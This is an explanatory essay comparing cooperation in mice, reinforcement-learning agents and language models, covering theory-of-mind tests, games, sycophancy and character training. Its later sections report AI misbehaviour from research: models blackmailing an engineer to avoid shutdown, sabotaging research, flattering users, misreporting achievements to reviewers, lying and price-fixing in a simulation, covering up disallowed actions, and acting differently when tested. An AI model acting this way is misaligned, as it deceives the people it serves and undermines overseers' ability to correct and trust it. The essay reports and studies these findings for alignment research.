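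Many human studies of "inter-brain synchrony" use sensors outside the head to look for matching brain rhythms. *Inter-brain functional connectivity* questions common measures of this kind because they assume that two people's brain rhythms peak at the same frequency, when usually they don't. This criticism doesn't apply to the mouse study, whose method doesn't depend on matching rhythms, but it does make it harder to use the human studies as evidence that the mouse results extend to people.

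### Learning to poke at the same moment

Two of the senior researchers behind the mouse study, Weizhe Hong and Jonathan Kao, later worked with a largely different team to study cooperation. Unlike fighting and chasing, cooperation requires agreement between the animals. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, separated two thirsty mice with a clear, perforated divider. Each side had a hole at one end for the mouse to poke its nose into and a water spout at the other. At first, each mouse got water for poking on its own. Later, both got water only if they poked at nearly the same time.

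The time limit was 3 seconds for the first five daily sessions, 1.5 seconds for the next ten, and 0.75 seconds for the last fifteen. Two mice that poke often will sometimes poke within the limit by chance, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of one mouse's behaviour to estimate how often that would happen. By the end of training, 76% of the 38 pairs did better than chance, 12 of them by a wide margin.

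The controls are the best part of this study. They help to separate real coordination from copying and from mice that simply fall into the same rhythm:

- With an opaque divider, pairs that had learned the task did much worse.
- When each mouse could get water alone, their pokes coincided no more often than chance.
- When the first mouse could get water alone but the second had to match it, the second also did no better than chance. If copying had been enough, it should have managed.
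- When one mouse had already drunk its fill, it poked much less and the pair failed.

Successful pairs of mice learned to coordinate their position and timing. They approached the divider more often, and a mouse that reached the hole first waited for its partner. They also touched or nearly touched noses across the divider just before poking. This contact increased by 159% over training, and the mice gradually turned from facing each other to facing partly towards the hole, so they could stay in contact and still poke quickly.

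Jiang and colleagues recorded nearly 12,800 neurons in the mice's anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion, pain and social decisions. Some neurons tracked the mouse's own distance from the hole and others tracked its partner's. Behind the opaque divider, the share of neurons tracking the partner fell by 76%, while the share tracking the mouse's own position fell by 23%. Mice with more partner-tracking neurons cooperated better, although this explained only about 18% of the differences in cooperation between mice. The share of neurons tracking a mouse's own position was not related to how well it cooperated.

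### The same task on a grid

The artificial version is an eight-by-eight grid with a barrier down the middle. Each agent has to reach a "nose-poke" tile within two time steps of its partner and then go to a "water" tile. After every success, the tiles move to new places, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a fixed route. The reward for a session is:

reward = 4 × joint successes − 0.5 × missed pokes − 0.1 × other steps

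Two joint successes, four misses and 100 other steps would give a total reward of 8 − 2 − 10 = −4, so the rewards favor agents that are both quick and well timed. Early in training, the agents also received a curiosity reward to encourage exploration. The same kind of reward drew artificial fish to their tank mates.

Like the mice, the agents learned to wait. An agent that had nearly reached its tile would stand still or step back if its partner was still far from its own. The agents didn't develop approaches or nose contact, which isn't surprising, because the program gives each agent its partner's exact coordinates, while a mouse has to go and look. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents without those coordinates, and these agents learned to get water alone but not together. Coordination also failed when one agent received random rewards unrelated to poking, much as it did when one mouse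 wasn't thirsty.

In cooperating agents, more of the network's activity represented the partner's position, and less represented the agent's own, than in agents that had learned to work alone. Jiang and colleagues also found two kinds of unit, which they named after the decision each seemed to support. "Hold" units were active when an agent was near its tile and its partner was far away, and "proceed" units were active when both were close.

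The team disrupted neural activity in both the mice and the agents. In mice, a drug that silenced the anterior cingulate cortex reduced the number of successes but not the number of misses. It also reduced approaching, waiting and nose contact, but didn't affect how much the mice moved or preferred company in separate tests. Silencing the region with light for one second before a poke reduced success, but silencing it just after a poke had no effect on the next attempt. In the agents, removing the proceed units cut the total number of pokes by 73%. Removing the hold units left the total about the same but caused more misses, because agents no longer held back when their partner was far away. Removing the same number of random units had little effect.

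Those results show that both the agents and the mice rely on activity related to the task, but the two kinds of damage are hardly equivalent. Jiang and colleagues removed units with particular roles from the agents, whereas in the mice they silenced a large part of a brain region that does many other things. They say the causal role of the specific signals in the mice remains untested. Removing the agents' hold units also caused extra misses, which silencing the mouse region did not.

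### The drive or the task?

Zhang and colleagues compare mice with each other and agents with each other, then point out features that the two sets of results share. Jiang and colleagues do much the same. Neither mouse study compares a mouse's brain activity directly with an agent's, as representational similarity analysis would. Shared features can be informative, but the researchers chose which ones to look for, and it is easier to notice that both systems track a partner than to measure how differently they do it.

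The tasks themselves require many of the features. A programmer writing a controller for the poking game by hand would need a variable for the partner's distance and rules to wait when the partner is far away and go ahead when it is near. Any system that plays the game well, with or without a brain, must do something equivalent. Jiang and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that their principles may be requirements for any intelligent system that cooperates in real time. If they are right, finding those principles in an agent shows that it has solved the problem, but gives little reason to expect it to resemble a mouse in other ways.

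The poking agents also had no social drive. Apart from the early curiosity reward, they were rewarded only for succeeding at poking in unison, and they needed each other only to get that reward. Mice have evolved social drives, yet the agents developed the same waiting and the same attention to the partner's position without any. An external reward that depends on a partner therefore seems to be enough for these abilities. This is some evidence that theory of mind, or at least its simplest ingredients, can arise in anything that has to predict others, whatever its motives. The evidence is limited, because tracking where a partner stands is much simpler than working out what it believes.

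The chasers lacked shared activity when they weren't rewarded for collisions, which shows that what an agent is rewarded for affects what its network keeps track of. But the poking agents suggest that the reward doesn't have to be social, as long as earning it depends on what another agent does. Of the three studies, only the one with people used a reward meant to imitate a human social motive, and it didn't test agents that had the same information without the motive.

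The mice in the poking study also lived in pairs. The day after their last training session, Jiang and colleagues watched them in their home cages, with a water bottle available. The pairs that cooperated best sniffed, groomed and huddled with each other no more than the rest did, so general sociability doesn't seem to explain their success. But all the mice could enjoy their partner's company without earning a reward for it. The agents' reward would have given them no reason to seek out a partner that could no longer help them score.

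## Can language models seem socially human without social drives?

The poking agents learned to track a partner without any social drive, but they only had to know where the partner stood. Large language models handle much more complex social tasks, such as explaining why a joke hurt somebody's feelings or drafting a tactful apology. They learned most of this without a body, a caregiver or any need for company. It is hard to see how they could do this if understanding people required a social drive.

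Language models are still an imperfect control. They learn from text written by people with social drives, and developers then train them with rewards, some of which depend on what people think of their answers.

### Prediction first, reward later

In the first stage, called pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. For each prediction it incurs a penalty:

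penalty = −ln p(the word that actually came next)

The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that word a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's connections to lower the average penalty. The formula is the same whether the text is a recipe or a love letter, and it has no term for anyone's company, welfare or opinion.

A network that has had only this training is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires a model of the people in it. One of their examples is a story that a base version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, continued. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue this story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what Linda doesn't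 know and what David wants.

In the later stage, post-training, developers reward some answers over others. According to Marks and colleagues, the base model can already simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

On Byrnes's account, a child copies people because it wants to, while a base model copies them because training changes it until it does, whether or not it has anything like a wish to.

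### Theory-of-mind tests and altered versions

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider set of tests. It matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony.

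Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to a story could undo such results. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, passed the original test but still predicted that the person would believe the transparent bag contained chocolate.

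Models have improved a lot since then, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the leading ones as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but failing easily after simple changes to the tests. Marks and colleagues attribute similar mistakes on altered riddles to the network's limited abilities. People also misread familiar riddles when someone changes a word, so researchers need to test people on the altered stories before treating a model's failure as proof that it has no theory of mind.

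Looking inside the network gives better evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained simple decoders on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, while the models processed false-belief stories. Suppose Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. The decoders could separately recover Maxi's belief (blue) and what the reader knows (green). When the researchers shifted the activity in the directions the decoders had found, the models' answers changed, even on tasks the decoders hadn't been trained for. This means the information was affecting the answers. The belief representations were better in larger models and in models with extra training on following instructions, so training on prediction may not fully explain them.

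The ability to understand other minds can also be separate from the ability to understand one's own. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) tests models' behavior rather than their answers about a story, and reports selective deficits in how they represent their own mental states. As CogGym showed, even the best models' everyday social judgments differ noticeably from people's.

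### Playing games with people and programs

In a repeated game, a model has to use its understanding of the other player rather than just observe, as it does in a story test. Elif Akata and colleagues did much of the early work in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025). GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, it never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once.

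GPT-4 did worse at Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred event even when its partner alternated, although it could predict the alternation when asked. It coordinated better, including with human players, when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

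Later models differed widely in the same game. By the last rounds in *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 models coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o pairs coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 pairs mostly failed to coordinate.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 251 people. In its inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Each participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. The table shows some of the results. "Predicting first" means the model had to predict the employer's choice, and its own move followed from that prediction.

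| Player | Average payoff (0 to 1) | Rounds worked | Rounds with a change of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.56 | 47% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.50 | 40% | 39% |

Without any special prompt, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned about as much as people. Better mind-reading can't explain all the gains from predicting first, because GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini all earned more, although only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. The models had been shirking in nearly every round, and presumably much of the improvement came from doing so less often, which made them harder to exploit.

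People and GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. People's scores fell slightly as the opponent became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose. GPT-5 also outscored people against all three programs, so it departed from the human pattern by being more skilled.

The models also varied far less than people did. Many runs of one model with one prompt resemble one player playing repeatedly, so a model can match the human average and still fail to reproduce most of the human distribution.

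### Is a high rating a kind of approval?

Chat models go through more than prediction, and one common part of post-training resembles a social drive. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network learns to give each answer a score that fits those choices:

p(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that the rater will choose A about 73% of the time. The language model then practises, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common. Developers often subtract a charge for moving away from the earlier model:

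reward = score − β × ln [p(answer) now / p(answer) before]

With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of about 0.23. The penalty keeps the model close to its imitation of human text, while the score pushes it towards whatever raters like. A smaller β gives the score more influence.

This reward depends on other people's opinions, so a model trained on it has learned with something like a social drive. But it differs from Byrnes's Approval Reward, which responds to the agent's own thoughts. This reward responds to the text of an answer, so a model can earn it without representing a rater. Approval also keeps shaping a person's desires for life, whereas a typical chat model's reward stops when training does, and a user's thanks doesn't change the network's connections. Ratings are closer to the secret reward button in Byrnes's robot thought experiment.

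### Flattery

If ratings work like that button, models should learn to please people even when that doesn't help them. This is called sycophancy, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives an example. A user who asks "I should go to the restaurant instead of the movie, right?" may get a different recommendation from one who asks the reverse, even if nothing else has changed. The paper compares this to people's habit of giving researchers answers that make them look good.

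In a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied to its correct answer by saying they didn't think it was right. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, and raters sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. But the models already flattered users before they were trained on ratings, and only some forms of flattery increased afterwards. Human text contains many examples of people agreeing with each other, so models probably learn some of this behaviour by imitation and some from ratings.

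An accident in April 2025 suggests the same thing. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after it began praising almost anything users said. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The update included other changes too, so the effect of the new reward can't be cleanly separated from theirs.

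Training can reduce flattery. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues did this by training models on made-up examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents invented training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Anthropic's work on *persona vectors* traces traits such as flattery to patterns of activity inside the network.

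These successes concern misbehaviour that a benchmark can measure. Flattery about a poem is easier to detect than exaggerated claims about what a long piece of work achieved. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI write-ups that convinced reviewers of achievements that hadn't happened, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. This is one researcher's experience, but it is what we would expect if AIs were rewarded for seeming successful.

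### Training a character

Developers also try to give a model good character directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure they had found in Claude 4. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of the tests.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient training set, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems and Claude gave thoughtful answers, without facing any dilemmas itself. This cut misbehaviour to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much text as the dilemmas had needed for the same result. The improvement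 depended on the quality of the advice. When Claude hadn't revised its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also went back to imitation, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its training text suggests an AI would do, and a lot of science fiction shows AIs doing sinister things.

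The effects of this training are limited. Training directly on the dilemmas improved scores on them but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas a kind person doesn't usually become less kind when called by the wrong name. Even Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

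Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He works at the same company, so the difference in tone from *Teaching Claude Why* deserves serious attention.

Researchers also disagree about whether character survives later rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and that the model kept improving. But they used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, which encourage the same behaviour as the documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about badly behaved AIs made a model worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems.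 On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad AIs. The results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different models and documents. But the OpenAI experiment is closer to the situation people worry about, in which most of the later training has nothing to do with character.

### Did the models copy the motives too?

These results can be read as showing that human-like social cognition needs no social drive, and for theory of mind that looks largely right. Networks trained to predict text learned to track what characters know and want, and GPT-5 can outguess people in a simple contest. Language models have had abundant language but no company, whereas the deaf adults in Nicaragua who struggled with false beliefs had company but limited language. Both cases suggest that much of our understanding of minds is stored in language,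 as Heyes would expect.

People with social drives had to work out how minds behave and write it down before a network could learn it from text. An agent that starts without human writing, like those in Cleanup or on the perceptual-crossing circle, might still need a social drive to keep it among others long enough to learn.

Imitation may copy what people do without copying what makes them do it, though some evidence counts against a simple version of this view. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to write computer code with hidden security holes, and the models then began to talk about wanting to harm people. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had openly asked for insecure code. A set of separate habits wouldn't spread like that. The training seems instead to have changed how the model represented the character it was portraying,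 including what that character wanted. The network also uses many of the same internal patterns for the Assistant's traits as for the traits of people in stories.

People may not be so different from language models. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people learn from others what is appropriate, and that this guides them more often than reward does.

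A language model may copy something that works like a motive, but the copy may not last. In Byrnes's model of the brain, innate rewards keep renewing a person's kindness. In a language model, only further training can renew a copied motive, and more and more of that training rewards finishing tasks. Such training rewards dishonesty when it finishes a task faster and nobody catches it.

Some behavior of language models may come from reward-driven training, though each example has another possible explanation. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Reward-driven training could be the cause, but the model could also have been faithfully imitating a ruthless businessman, which is close to what it was instructed to do. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have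 attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and his team is investigating why.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, though it would be a close call. But he remains very worried about future models.

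### Evidence that would tell

Both readings could be true, because a model might understand people without a social drive and still fail to care about them reliably. To test the claim about understanding, researchers need base models, which have not yet been trained on human ratings of their answers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examines 41 models whose networks are public, and collections like this make such tests easier. A stronger test would train new base models on text that leaves out most talk about thoughts and feelings. If they still learned to predict what mistaken people will do, descriptions of behaviour would be enough to learn this.

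To test whether copied motives last, researchers could make several copies of one chat model and train each for a long time on a different reward:

- Success at tasks where deceiving or neglecting others never helps.
- Success at tasks where it often helps.
- Success at the same tempting tasks, plus a reward for the welfare of the others involved.

Researchers would test saved versions from different points in training, using situations unlike the training ones, where helping means giving something up and nobody seems to be watching. If the motives are robust, all three copies should stay considerate. If the imitation is shallow, the second should become steadily less considerate. If the third stayed considerate where the second didn't, that would be direct evidence that a social drive adds something imitation can't provide. Researchers would also need to change the AI's name, to see whether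 the good behaviour belongs to the system or to one role.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company already tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning. The harder problem is that capable models can often detect when they are being tested. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. A bad test result could therefore be as misleading as a good one. Reading the model's written reasoning may not resolve this, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers would also have to examine the network's internal activity and check whether a representation of someone's distress changes what the model does about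 it.
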